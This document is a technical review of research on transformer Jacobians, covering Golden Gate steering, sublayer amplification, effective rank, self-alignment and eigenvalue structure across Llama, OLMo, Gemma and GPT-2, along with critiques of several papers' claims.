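In a pilot steering experiment, Golden applied frozen Jacobians to inputs other than the ones they were computed from and tried to push a model's text toward a chosen topic. Golden computed the frozen Jacobian from the embeddings to a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and blended the result into that prompt's activations at the same layer. In the three pilot examples, Llama 3.1 8B continued a sentence about visiting Arizona with a hike on the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge", Qwen 3 8B described a painting of the bridge, and Gemma 3 12B continued a sentence about New York with a Broadway show named after the bridge.

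Golden takes the success as evidence that the matrix captures real semantic representations, but there is a simpler reading. If the matrix has a stable rank near 1, it sends almost any input to a multiple of its leading left singular vector u₁, so blending in the result is close to adding a fixed vector, as ordinary steering does. The experiment would then show that u₁ points toward the Golden Gate Bridge, but not that the matrix describes the model's response to a new prompt. Adding u₁ alone at the same strength would test this.

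## How strongly do the attention and MLP sublayers amplify a small change?

The frozen Jacobian ignores how gates, normalisation scales and attention weights respond to a change, so researchers measure amplification with the ordinary Jacobian. In the language models they have examined, both sublayers amplify changes in some directions. The Jacobian norms greatly overstate how much an actual change grows as it passes through the network.

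Jaca and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1. They repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini-instruct, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter model, and report qualitatively identical results, but refer readers to Jaca's bachelor's thesis for the details.

### The MLP on its own

In the DeepSeek model, the spectral norm of the MLP's Jacobian exceeds 1 at every layer. This only requires the MLP to stretch one direction out of 1,536. A more informative measure is the average expansion, the mean squared length of the response to a random change of length 1. It exceeds 1 everywhere except in the first few layers, so the MLP also enlarges typical changes in most of the network. Both quantities increase toward the final layers, as do the gate values s and the gate sensitivities t.

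These figures leave out the normalisation before the MLP and therefore the factor 1/r, where r is the root mean square of the token's vector. Jaca and colleagues do not report r, so we cannot tell from their results how much the normalised sublayer amplifies a small change.

The threshold of 1 also loses its meaning once we add the skip connection. For a random change e of length 1, the mean squared length of the result is

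mean of ‖(I + R)e‖² = 1 + ‖R‖²/d + 2 tr(R)/d

where ‖R‖² is the sum of R's squared entries and tr(R) is the sum of its diagonal entries. The middle term is the update's average expansion. If the trace is zero, even an update with a small average expansion makes a typical change slightly longer. The sublayer shrinks typical changes only if the trace is negative enough to outweigh the middle term. Depletion neurons push the trace down. Jaca and colleagues compute the MLP's exact Jacobian for each token, so they could get the trace at almost no extra cost.

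### Estimating the MLP's expansion without its Jacobian

The estimate of Jaca and colleagues, which drops the cross terms between neurons, has this form for a gated MLP with n neurons:

average expansion ≈ ‖W_down‖² (‖W_gate‖² × mean of t² + ‖W_up‖² × mean of s²) / (dn)

where ‖W‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and the means run over the neurons. For a plain MLP, the bracket becomes ‖W_in‖² times the mean squared slope.

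We can try the plain version on the three-neuron ReLU example. Its weight matrices have squared norms of 4 and 6, and two of the three neurons are active at both (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), so the estimate is 4 × 6 × (2/3) / (2 × 3) = 2.67 at both points. The exact values are 3 and 2.5, respectively. The estimate misses this difference because it includes the number of active neurons but not which ones they are.

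The estimate assumes that the cross terms cancel and that the neurons' weight vectors have similar lengths. Jaca and colleagues tested both assumptions and found that they hold reasonably well, with the largest deviations in the last few layers. The estimate for gated MLPs also ignores any overlap between a neuron's gate and up vectors.

The estimate closely matches the exact values, with the main exceptions in the second and third layers. Jaca and colleagues attribute these exceptions to outlier tokens whose perturbation aligns with the Jacobian's dominant direction. But the average expansion covers all directions equally, so the direction of a perturbation can't affect it. A more likely cause is that a few tokens produce very large values of s and t in certain neurons. If those neurons have unusually long weight vectors, an estimate based on average lengths would be too low.

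In their conclusion they call the formula a "weight-only diagnostic", which is not quite right because the means of s² and t² come from running the model on a text.

### Attention across a whole text

For attention, Jaca and colleagues estimated one norm for the full grid of tokens. It exceeds 1 at every layer and grows roughly as √N, where N is the number of tokens. The norms of the weight products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O also exceed 1 at every layer.

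They attribute the input-dependent amplification to the key and query paths. They argue that because attention weights sum to 1, the value path only mixes value vectors and can't stretch a change by more than the norm of W_VW_O. This limit holds for each output token separately but not for the whole text, because many output tokens can attend to the same source token. Amplification through the value path alone can then grow as √N for N tokens, as in the bound of Castin and colleagues. Even if every token gives only half its attention to the first one, the factor for 3,096 tokens is about 28 before counting the weight matrices. If every token spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the matrix of attention weights would have a norm below 2 for any text length.

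Trained transformers often give a few tokens a large share of the attention, a pattern called an attention sink. The √N growth could therefore come mainly from the value path. Repeating the power iteration with the attention weights held constant would measure how much of the growth comes from that path. The growth may also vary between models, since Castin and colleagues found growth closer to the fourth root of N in BERT.

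The whole-text norm also makes the sublayers hard to compare. A longer text systematically raises attention's norm but not the MLP's, which is the largest of the MLP's norms at individual tokens.

Jaca and colleagues conclude from attention entropies of 0.4 to 0.8 of the maximum that attention does not become one-hot, so the key and query paths remain active. But the entropy does not determine how active they are. With 100 source tokens, a head that attends evenly to 16 of them has about 0.6 of the maximum entropy, as does a head that gives 55 per cent of its attention to one token and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99. The norm of the softmax Jacobian is 0.06 for the first head and 0.25 for the second.

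In a separate experiment, Jaca and colleagues tested whether attention carries a small change forward during text generation. They let each token attend only to the most recent w tokens, and counted how many tokens the model generated before a run with a slightly perturbed prompt produced a different token from the original run. With w = 1, the runs never diverged, because no information passes between tokens. With very small windows, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they never diverged, because the perturbed prompt left the attention window while the generated tokens were still identical. With large windows, they diverged again, but after a delay. A change to the prompt therefore affects the text only while attention can still reach it, but Jaca and colleagues did not measure how much attention amplifies the change in this experiment.

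### Following an actual change through the layers

Jaca and colleagues tested the effect of complete layers by displacing one token's starting vector a small distance and measuring how far the activations moved at each later layer. The displacement grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers.

In the level part, the displacement was proportional to the initial distance raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. A linear response gives a power of 1, so the Jacobians describe changes of this size well. The relation broke down below the float16 rounding floor of about 0.0005. The distances used in the text-generation experiments, 0.00035 and 0.0004, are below that floor, but they can still have a measurable effect because the early layers enlarge them.

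Any smooth function responds linearly to small enough changes, so an exponent near 1 does not confirm the norms. The change in displacement with depth is better evidence. If each of 15 middle layers doubled the displacement, it would grow more than 30,000-fold, but it hardly grew. It shrank in the last layers, where the MLP's expansion is greatest. The product of the layers' norms is only an upper limit on growth. Jaca and colleagues suggest that the middle layers mix information from the context and the last layers determine the next token, but they did not test this.

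During text generation, the activations in about 90 per cent of pairs of runs stayed close, and sometimes moved closer, until one run chose a different token. The distance between the activations then jumped. An exponential curve, which would fit steady amplification, usually fitted these distances poorly.

Normalisation may limit how much a small change grows. In *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025), Tomihari and Karakida study networks that apply the same attention layer repeatedly, and find that normalisation regularises the spectrum of the layer's Jacobian. Jaca and colleagues summarise the result as a largest Lyapunov exponent near zero, which means that small changes neither grow nor shrink exponentially over many steps. The comparison with language models is loose because these networks have no MLPs, causal masking or positional encoding, and a language model uses different weights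 at every layer.

### Comparing attention with the MLP in GPT-2

Vo and Tong computed the last token's update Jacobian for both sublayers of GPT-2, using single sentences from a small Shakespeare corpus. Across 600 samples, the spectral norms were typically between 15 and 45 in layers 2 to 10, and higher in the first and last of the 12 layers. Adding the skip connection changes a norm by at most 1, so the full sublayer Jacobians in layers 2 to 10 typically have norms between about 14 and 46.

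Vo and Tong consider these middle values moderate and think they help keep training stable. But ten sublayers that each stretched the same direction 15-fold would enlarge a change more than 500 billion times. If GPT-2 is stable, it is because successive sublayers do not keep stretching the same direction, and the size of each norm explains little of that stability.

They also interpret the high values at both ends as a sign of three phases, in which the model extracts features, refines them and prepares its output. But the peak in the first layer could simply come from the factor 1/r in the update Jacobian, which is large if the token's vector is still short when it enters the first block. The peak in the last layer is more likely due to larger weights or gains, because 1/r would explain it only if the vector became short again. Measuring r at each layer would help separate these explanations.

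Vo and Tong compare how concentrated the sublayers' responses are by dividing the second singular value by the first, a ratio they call eigenvalue decay. In 300 samples it was consistently higher for attention than for the MLP. They conclude that attention concentrates its response in fewer directions, but a higher ratio implies the opposite. If σ₁ is 30 and σ₂ is 27, the ratio is 0.9 and two directions matter almost equally. If σ₂ is 3, the ratio is 0.1 and one direction dominates. Their data therefore suggest that the leading direction is more dominant in the MLP, which undermines their account of attention as selective and the MLP as broad.

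Even when we read it correctly, the ratio does not measure how many directions matter. A matrix with two equal singular values and no others has a ratio of 1 and an effective rank of 2, while a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 767 of 5 has a ratio of 0.5 and a stable rank of about 193. The effective rank would be a better measure, and Vo and Tong could compute it from the Jacobians they already decompose. The comparison would still cover only the last token's response to its own input, which leaves out everything attention brings from other tokens.

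### Training attention to respond less

Yudin and colleagues checked their bounds against the true norm of the attention Jacobian for each head and layer of ViT-L. They also computed the bounds for the vision part of Qwen3-VL-4B, which turns each image into about 1,500 tokens, but found the true norms too computationally demanding to calculate. For that model, their bound is the lowest of those they compared, but we don't know how close it is to the true norm.

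The softmax penalty in their training experiment, which they call JaSMin, adds the logarithm of the largest bound on the softmax norm in each head to the training loss. The penalty pushes attention to be either nearly one-hot or nearly even, because the softmax norm is small in both cases. A second version penalises the ratio between the bounds on the first and k-th singular values of the softmax Jacobian, which encourages attention to spread evenly over at least k tokens.

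The table adds the ratio penalty, a stronger attack and two more datasets to the CIFAR-100 results given earlier. Each number is the percentage of images that ViT-B, a smaller vision transformer, classified correctly after fine-tuning. PGD could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range, and AutoAttack, the stronger attack, by up to 2/255. The weight penalty, from Hu and colleagues, limits the norms of the query, key and value matrices.

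| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | No penalty | 91.1 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax norm | 88.8 | 18.9 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax ratio, k = 10 | 91.1 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Weights | 90.1 | 12.6 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | No penalty | 98.6 | 19.7 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax norm | 96.7 | 24.2 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax ratio, k = 10 | 98.2 | 26.4 | 2.8 |
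| CIFAR-10 | Weights | 97.7 | 24.2 | 4.4 |
| Imagenette | No penalty | 98.0 | 15.1 | 6.9 |
| Imagenette | Softmax ratio, k = 30 | 97.1 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| Imagenette | Weights (query only) | 98.1 | 16.0 | 7.3 |

The gains from the softmax penalties are small, and no version classified more than 12 per cent of images correctly under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the ratio penalty improved accuracy under both attacks without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the weight penalty did as well under attack as the softmax norm penalty and lost less accuracy on unaltered images.

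The drop in the norm of the whole model's Jacobian under the softmax penalty is only indirect evidence about attention, because that norm also depends on the MLPs and on how the layers align. Yudin and colleagues did not compare the attention sublayers' own norms before and after training, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from attention.

The ratio penalty does not carry over directly to language models because, with causal masking, the first k − 1 tokens have fewer than k sources to attend to, so the ratio has no upper limit. The softmax norm penalty avoids this problem, but the training experiments used only image classifiers.

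### The rank of a Jacobian and the rank of the activations

A sublayer's Jacobian and the rank of the activations can each change without the other. The Jacobian describes how the sublayer's output responds to small changes at one input, while the rank is the number of directions in which the tokens of a text differ.

Suppose four tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). They vary equally in two directions, so their effective rank is 2. Suppose an MLP then adds (10, 0) to the first vector, (−10, 0) to the second and nothing to the others, and that its output is constant near each of the four vectors. Its update Jacobian is zero at every token, so the full Jacobian is the identity. But the first two vectors are now (11, 0) and (−11, 0), and the effective rank of all four drops to 1.05 by the entropy measure. Conversely, a sublayer that doubled every vector would have an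 update Jacobian equal to the identity but would leave the effective rank at 2.

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measures the effective rank of the activations. For each prompt and layer, Eliasof subtracts the average token vector, computes the covariance between token positions and applies the entropy measure to its eigenvalues. In the models studied, this rank typically falls to a minimum in an early or middle layer and then rises again. Eliasof recorded activations before attention, after attention and after the MLP, using 240 multiple-choice prompts with Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

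At the layer with the minimum, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4 per cent on average and the MLP lowered it by 6.6 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals are wide, from 1.3 to 10.6 per cent for attention and 1.7 to 12.9 per cent for the MLP. Attention raised the rank and the MLP lowered it in both models on all three datasets.

The activation measurements can't show that attention's Jacobian has a higher rank than the MLP's, although the ratios from GPT-2 also suggest that attention is less dominated by one direction. Attention can raise the rank of the activations by giving each token a different mixture of the others, even if each token's own Jacobian has a low rank. The MLP can lower that rank by adding a large vector to a few tokens, as in the example, whatever the rank of its Jacobian. To compare activation rank with Jacobian rank, we would have to compute the Jacobians of both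 sublayers on Eliasof's prompts at the same layer.

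## How many directions does a whole block respond to, and how does this change with depth?

The number of directions a block responds to depends on whether we count them in the full Jacobian J or in the update Jacobian R. The skip connection passes every direction through, so J can have an effective rank in the thousands even if the block's update responds to only ten directions.

### How the identity changes the count

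Suppose R is a symmetric 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with ten eigenvalues of 4 and the rest zero. Its ten non-zero singular values are equal, so its effective rank is 10 by all three measures. J = I + R has ten singular values of 5 and 4,086 of 1. Their squares add to 250 + 4,086 = 4,336, so the ten strong directions account for only 6 per cent of the total, and J's effective rank by the entropy measure is about 3,600.

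The identity's influence fades as the update grows. In the table, ‖R‖/‖J‖ is the ratio of the two Frobenius norms.

| Ten eigenvalues of R | ‖R‖/‖J‖ | R, all measures | J, entropy measure | J, participation ratio | J, stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 10 | 3,600 | 1,820 | 173 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 10 | 360 | 37 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 10 | 15 | 11 | 10 |

The update responds to ten directions in every row, so J's effective rank can change from one block to the next simply because the update became larger or smaller.

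Everett tracks the same balance with the branch-to-skip ratio, ‖R‖/‖I‖. In her random 48-block MLP networks, the effective rank of the product of the blocks' Jacobians collapses without skip connections. With a skip connection around every fourth block, the rank falls through the MLPs in between and recovers at each skip. Scaling every update by 1/√48 preserves nearly all the rank, but she warns that the network then behaves more like an ensemble of shallow networks than a deep one. A high effective rank of J can therefore be a sign that the block changes its input very little.

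### Measurements across depth in Llama

Fernando and Guitchounts computed J for every block of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, at the last token of each of 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They studied OLMo before training, after 471,000 steps, and after the last of about 1.41 million pretraining steps. All their numbers come from blocks that process the last token without the rest of the passage.

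They measured self-alignment as the overlap between the 64 strongest input directions and the 64 strongest output directions of each block's mean Jacobian. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace, and about 64/4,096 = 0.016 for unrelated subspaces in 4,096 dimensions.

| Llama blocks | Condition number | Mean self-alignment of J |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | About 10⁶ | 0.07 |
| 5–19 | 10² to 10³ | 0.30 |
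| 20–31 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 0.56 |

The condition number is high at both ends of the network and low in the middle, and OLMo and Gemma show a similar pattern. It changes mostly because the smallest singular value changes, since the largest is fairly stable through the middle and late blocks. A block can therefore have a high condition number and still respond to many directions. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix with one diagonal entry reduced to 0.000001 has a condition number of a million and an effective rank of 4,095. In a block, a very small singular value means the update almost cancels the incoming change along one direction.

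Fernando and Guitchounts also count expanding modes, the eigenvalues of J with an absolute value above 1. In Llama's blocks 5 to 19, only 17 to 30 per cent of the eigenvalues are expanding. Each eigenvalue of J is 1 + μ, where μ is an eigenvalue of R. Its absolute value can be below 1 only if μ has a negative real part, so at least 70 per cent of the eigenvalues of the mean update have negative real parts in these blocks. A random update, with eigenvalues spread evenly around zero, would expand slightly more than half of the modes. Llama's middle blocks therefore tend to counteract incoming changes, as depletion neurons do.

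That conclusion is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. An appendix lists 33 to 61 per cent of modes as expanding and condition numbers of 84 to 10⁵, with no explanation of why these figures differ from those in the main text.

Effective rank most directly measures how many directions a block responds to, but Fernando and Guitchounts report few values for single blocks. They give an entropy-based effective rank of about 436 for Llama's last block, which is probably too low because they kept only 512 singular values, and the measure can't exceed the number kept. Their appendix gives participation ratios between 9 and 1,860 for single blocks. The entropy-based rank is never smaller than the participation ratio, so for the block at the top of that range it is at least 1,860, well above 512.

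An update of about ten directions could produce either end of that range. In the table above, the participation ratio of J falls from 1,820 to 11 as the ten eigenvalues rise from 4 to 100. We would need the effective rank of R to tell a broad update from a small one, but Fernando and Guitchounts do not report it, although they computed R for every block.

### Why late blocks look symmetric

In Llama, the self-alignment of J rises from 0.04 at block 2 to 0.70 at block 29. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a change from near-pure rotation to near-symmetry, which suggests that early and late blocks do different kinds of computation. Most of the change could instead come from the identity term that the residual connection adds to J.

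Self-alignment measures whether a block writes to the directions it reads most strongly, so "rotation" is also a misleading name for low self-alignment. For example, a matrix that rotates one plane by 90 degrees and triples lengths in it, and rotates a second plane by 90 degrees without changing lengths, makes every vector perpendicular to where it started. But its two strongest input directions and its two strongest output directions both span the first plane, so the self-alignment of those two is 1. Conversely, a matrix that sends a vector a to a perpendicular vector b, and every vector perpendicular to a to zero, has a self-alignment of 0 for its strongest direction, but it rotates no plane because all its eigenvalues are zero.

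The identity raises this overlap because it writes every direction back to itself. If v is a right singular vector of J with singular value σ, the matching left singular vector is

u = (v + Rv)/σ

When Rv is short compared with v, u is almost the same as v, whatever R does.

If a block's update reads a direction a and writes s times a perpendicular direction b, the input and output directions of its Jacobian R have no overlap at any value of s. For the whole block's Jacobian, J = I + R, the squared overlap between the leading input and output directions is 4/(4 + s²), which is 0.94 for s = 0.5, 0.80 for s = 1, 0.20 for s = 4 and 0.04 for s = 10. The overlap falls as the update gets stronger, even though the update reads and writes the same directions in every case.

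Fernando and Guitchounts tested the role of the identity by measuring R's self-alignment separately. It stays below about 0.20 at every block, while ‖R‖/‖J‖ falls from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth. They write that R's low self-alignment rules out the identity as the reason for J's growing symmetry, but then attribute that symmetry to the identity's growing dominance. The second interpretation fits their data. R's 0.20 is still about 12 times the chance level, though, so late updates may have some overlap of their own.

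A simple model reproduces the late-block figures without any overlap between R's input and output directions. It has 20 perpendicular pairs of input and output directions in 4,096 dimensions, with s² = 75 for each pair. This gives a ‖R‖/‖J‖ of 0.518. Of J's 64 leading directions, 20 come from the update and have a squared overlap of 0.05, while the other 44 come from the identity and have an overlap of 1, so the self-alignment is 0.70. The effective rank of R is 20, while the entropy measure of J is about 1,700. The published figures don't determine how many directions Llama's late updates have, because broader updates could give the same self-alignment.

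Their other measure of asymmetry, the Henrici departure, leads to the same conclusion. It comes from the Schur decomposition

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

where Q is a unitary matrix (the complex counterpart of a matrix with perpendicular unit columns), Λ is a diagonal matrix that contains the eigenvalues, and N has non-zero entries only above the diagonal. N is zero if and only if the matrix is normal. The Henrici departure is ‖N‖/‖J‖, and in Llama it falls from 0.91 to 0.47.

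Subtracting the identity from J changes only the eigenvalues:

R = Q(Λ − I + N)Q*

J and R therefore have the same N, so R's departure is J's departure times ‖J‖/‖R‖. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) has norm √6 and its N has norm 1, so its departure is 1/√6 ≈ 0.41. Adding the identity leaves N unchanged but increases the matrix's norm to √14, so the departure falls to 1/√14 ≈ 0.27.

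For Llama, the division gives R a departure of 0.91/0.963 = 0.94 at the early end and 0.47/0.518 = 0.91 at the late end, assuming that the published extremes of the two quantities come from the same blocks. R's departure therefore hardly changes with depth, while J's roughly halves.

### What training changes

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that training causes self-alignment to rise with depth. The table shows the mean self-alignment of J they report for early, middle and late blocks. The boundaries for Llama and OLMo are the same as above, and Gemma's middle blocks are 8 to 27.

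| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, fully pretrained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Self-alignment rises with depth even in the untrained model, from 0.016 at block 0 to nearly 1 by block 5. Training lowers it throughout the network, most strongly in the middle blocks, so the rise is spread over more blocks. This fits the explanation in the paper's results better than the claim in its abstract that the rise is learned.

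We would expect the untrained model's high values if random updates are small relative to the skip connection. In Everett's random Pre-Norm networks, the updates become smaller relative to the skip connection as the residual stream grows with depth.

The same growth occurs in transformers with attention. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives that the variance of the stream in a Pre-Norm transformer increases linearly with the number of layers, while the variance of each block's output stays constant, so late blocks affect the result much less. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) measured the stream's variance during training in models of several depths and found that it accumulates from layer to layer, while the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers grew only moderately. Neither paper measures Jacobians, but both support the idea that the normalisation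 factor 1/r falls with depth, which would make R smaller even if the sublayers' weights were equally strong at every layer.

We can convert Llama's ratios into Everett's branch-to-skip ratio if we assume the trace of R is close to zero. The update is then about 3.6 times the size of the identity at the early end and 0.6 times at the late end. If the trace is negative, both figures are too high.

Gemma's early blocks don't behave like an identity plus a random update. The overlap between their strongest input and output directions (self-alignment) is far below the chance level of 0.025 for a 2,560-dimensional model, and is only 0.0003 at block 9. This may be because the blocks read mostly from some coordinates of the residual stream and write mostly to others, which we could check by listing the largest entries of the leading singular vectors.

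### Complex eigenvalues in random matrices

About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues of the mean Jacobians come in complex pairs across all models and blocks. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations at every depth.

But almost all eigenvalues of a large random matrix are complex too. *How many eigenvalues of a random matrix are real?* (Edelman, Kostlan and Shub, 1994) proves that an n by n matrix of independent Gaussian entries has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues when n is large. For n = 4,096, about 51 are real and 98.8 per cent are complex. Adding the identity shifts every eigenvalue by 1 along the real axis, so it doesn't change which ones are complex.

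Trained Jacobians have slightly more real eigenvalues than Gaussian random matrices, about 82 if the share is exactly 2 per cent. *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016) quotes a formula for the variance of the Gaussian count. It gives a standard deviation of about 5.5, so 82 would be well outside the normal range. The paper also notes that Tao and Vu extended the √(2n/π) result to a larger class of random entries.

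A product of Gaussian matrices is a better comparison than a single one, because a block's update contains products of several matrices. *On the real spectrum of a product of Gaussian random matrices* (Simm, 2017) shows that a product of m such n × n matrices has about √(2nm/π) real eigenvalues. With n = 4,096, this is 72 (1.8 per cent) for two factors and 88 (2.2 per cent) for three. The match with the trained models is rough because Simm's matrices are square, whereas the MLP's weight matrices are rectangular. Still, we would expect 98 per cent of the eigenvalues to be complex without any training.

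The share of complex eigenvalues also includes rotations too small to matter. Fernando and Guitchounts count an eigenvalue as complex if its imaginary part exceeds 0.000001. An eigenvalue of 1 + 0.01i therefore counts, but it rotates its plane by only about half a degree.

The positions of the eigenvalues are more informative. Before training, OLMo's eigenvalues cluster tightly around 1 at every block after the first. After training they spread across the complex plane, so training makes the blocks turn some planes by larger angles. A larger random update would also do this. By the circular law of random matrix theory, the eigenvalues of a large Gaussian matrix R evenly fill a disc of radius ‖R‖/√d. If R were Gaussian and 0.6 times the size of the identity, J's eigenvalues would fill a disc of radius 0.6 around 1, and J would turn planes by up to 37 degrees.

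We can use N to compare trained and random updates of equal size. The squared norm of R is the sum of the squared sizes of its eigenvalues plus the squared norm of N. In a Gaussian matrix the two parts are equal, so the Henrici departure, the norm of N divided by the norm of R, is √0.5 = 0.71. For a product of three Gaussian matrices it is 0.87. We derived higher values for Llama's updates, 0.94 at the early end and 0.91 at the late end. Their eigenvalues are therefore typically smaller than those of a Gaussian matrix with the same norm, about 0.5 times as large at the early end and 0.6 times at the late end. Trained updates are strongly non-normal, but they rotate less than a Gaussian update of equal size would.

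### The product of all the blocks

A single block's Jacobian gives little information about how a change at one layer affects the final one, so Fernando and Guitchounts also multiply the mean Jacobians of successive blocks. For Llama, the entropy measure falls from about 436 for the last block alone to 6.7 for all 32 blocks. The measure is 5.9 for Gemma's 42 blocks and about 42 for OLMo's 32.

They describe this as a bottleneck in which only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive, and say that it limits how many independent features the network can pass from input to output. The effective rank doesn't support that claim. A matrix with seven singular values of 1,000 and 4,089 of 1 has an entropy-based effective rank of about 7.1, yet it leaves the length of inputs in the other 4,089 directions unchanged. A low effective rank means that a few directions are amplified far more than the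 rest. To find out whether the others disappear, we would have to look at the smaller singular values.

The fall is steepest when the early blocks are added to the product. Fernando and Guitchounts connect this to the large eigenvalues of those blocks, but the correlation across Llama's blocks is weak (−0.33, p = 0.06).

Keeping only 512 singular values affects these counts less for trained models than for untrained ones. Fernando and Guitchounts calculate the full product twice for each trained model, working backward from the last block for the main result and forward from the first block for a later experiment. The two calculations discard different parts of the product, but Llama's effective rank rises only from 6.7 to 7.1. OLMo's rises from 42 to 55.5, so the smaller number could be off by a quarter.

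For the untrained OLMo model, the product has an effective rank of about 326, and the last block alone has 4,006. Training lowers the product's count about eightfold, to 42. Fernando and Guitchounts write that training lowers the count by two orders of magnitude, which is true only if we compare the trained product with the untrained last block. The real fall for the product could be much larger than eightfold, because the untrained model's singular values are nearly equal and the calculation discards seven-eighths of them. Training still clearly concentrates the response, since 42 is far below the limit of 512 and the untrained count is not.

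They also cite Golden's stable ranks of 1 to 3 for Llama 3.2 3B as independent confirmation. Both results show narrowing with depth, but the numbers are not directly comparable because Golden used frozen Jacobians and a measure that gives lower counts.

### Removing the non-normal part

To find the cause of the narrowing, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied N in the Schur decomposition of every block's mean Jacobian by a factor between 0 and 2. They kept Q and the eigenvalues fixed and recalculated the effective rank of the full product. One control replaced N with a random matrix of the same norm, and the other kept N but replaced Q with a random unitary matrix.

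| Version of the Jacobians | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| N removed | 45.4 | 314 | 39.3 |
| As trained | 7.1 | 55.5 | 5.9 |
| N doubled | 2.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| N replaced with a random matrix | 216 | 349 | Not reported |
| Q replaced with a random matrix | 16.5 | 305 | Not reported |

Removing N raises the effective rank about sixfold in all three models, and doubling N lowers the rank further. In the untrained OLMo model, the same changes make almost no difference. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the bottleneck largely disappears without N. This fits OLMo, but Llama's effective rank without N is still only 45, about 1 per cent of its 4,096 dimensions. Llama's product would therefore favour a small set of directions even if every block had perpendicular eigenvectors.

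The controls suggest that the arrangement of N matters more than its size. A random matrix of the same norm raises the effective rank, probably because it spreads its response over all directions. But the random matrix also has entries below the diagonal, so adding it changes the eigenvalues, which the control was meant to preserve. In the other control, which uses a random Q, Llama's product still narrows to 16.5 but most of OLMo's narrowing disappears, so OLMo's narrowing depends on how the bases of different blocks line up.

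Fernando and Guitchounts repeated the experiment on R to check that the skip connection was not responsible. They decomposed R, scaled its N, and added the identity back. This cannot give a different answer in principle. J and R have the same Q and the same N, so scaling N in R and adding the identity gives exactly the matrix that they had already tested:

I + Q(Λ − I + cN)Q* = Q(Λ + cN)Q*

where c is the scaling factor. The small differences between their two versions, such as a 7.7-fold rise for Llama when they removed N from R and a 6.4-fold rise when they removed it from J, must come from the computation. One likely source is the order of the eigenvalues. The Schur decomposition allows any order, and each order has its own Q and N, so removing N can leave different matrices. A better test of the skip connection's role would multiply the R matrices without adding the identity, or vary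 the size of the identity.

### Activation communities

Fernando and Guitchounts also asked which coordinates of the residual stream the blocks amplify. They linked each coordinate to the 20 others whose activations correlated with it most strongly across the 1,000 passages, then divided the resulting network into communities of closely linked coordinates. They compared the amplification of the 10 per cent of coordinates whose links were spread most evenly across communities with that of the 10 per cent whose links were most concentrated. They measured amplification by the length of the coordinate's column in J, which is the size of the block's response to a small change in that coordinate.

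In the fully trained OLMo, coordinates with widely spread links had significantly longer columns in 24 of 32 blocks, compared with 14 after 471,000 steps and none before training. The typical difference at the end of training was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect also appeared in 16 of Llama's 32 blocks. In Gemma, it was positive in only four of 42 blocks and negative in 13.

These counts depend heavily on how Fernando and Guitchounts divided the network into communities. Three other methods gave 4, 8 and 12 significant blocks in the trained OLMo model, and 15, 1 and 3 in Llama. They chose their main method because its communities were the most stable, and they acknowledge that the size of the effect varies between methods.

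They found that the sign of the effect follows the self-alignment of J. The sign is mostly negative when self-alignment is below about 0.1 and positive when it is above about 0.5. They interpret this as a link between a block's type of computation and the network's communities. But self-alignment depends strongly on the size of the update relative to the identity, so the sign could follow the update's size instead. Repeating the comparison with R's columns and R's self-alignment would separate these two explanations.

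## How much does the Jacobian change between tokens, contexts and layers?

A block has a different Jacobian at every input, but the differences might be small. If the block stretches similar directions on every text, a few of its Jacobians, or their average, would describe it well. But their average may not resemble any individual Jacobian if the directions change between texts. Several results in the previous section come from mean Jacobians, so their reliability depends on how much the Jacobian varies.

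Aubry and colleagues have the broadest evidence that the directions stay similar. They compare update Jacobians between tokens and between blocks in more than 30 open language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Falcon, Pythia and GPT-2. They use "coupling" to mean the degree to which two Jacobians share their leading singular vectors.

### The coupling score

To score an update Jacobian R against another one, R′, which can come from a different token or a different block:

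1. Decompose R′ and keep its K leading left and right singular vectors as the columns of U′ and V′.
2. Compute the K by K matrix C = U′ᵀRV′. Its entry in row i and column j is R's response along the i-th output direction of R′ to a change along the j-th input direction of R′.
3. Subtract S, the diagonal matrix of R's K largest singular values. If R and R′ have the same leading singular vectors in the same order, C equals S and nothing remains.
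4. Divide the Frobenius norm of C − S by the sum of R's K largest singular values, and subtract the result from 1.

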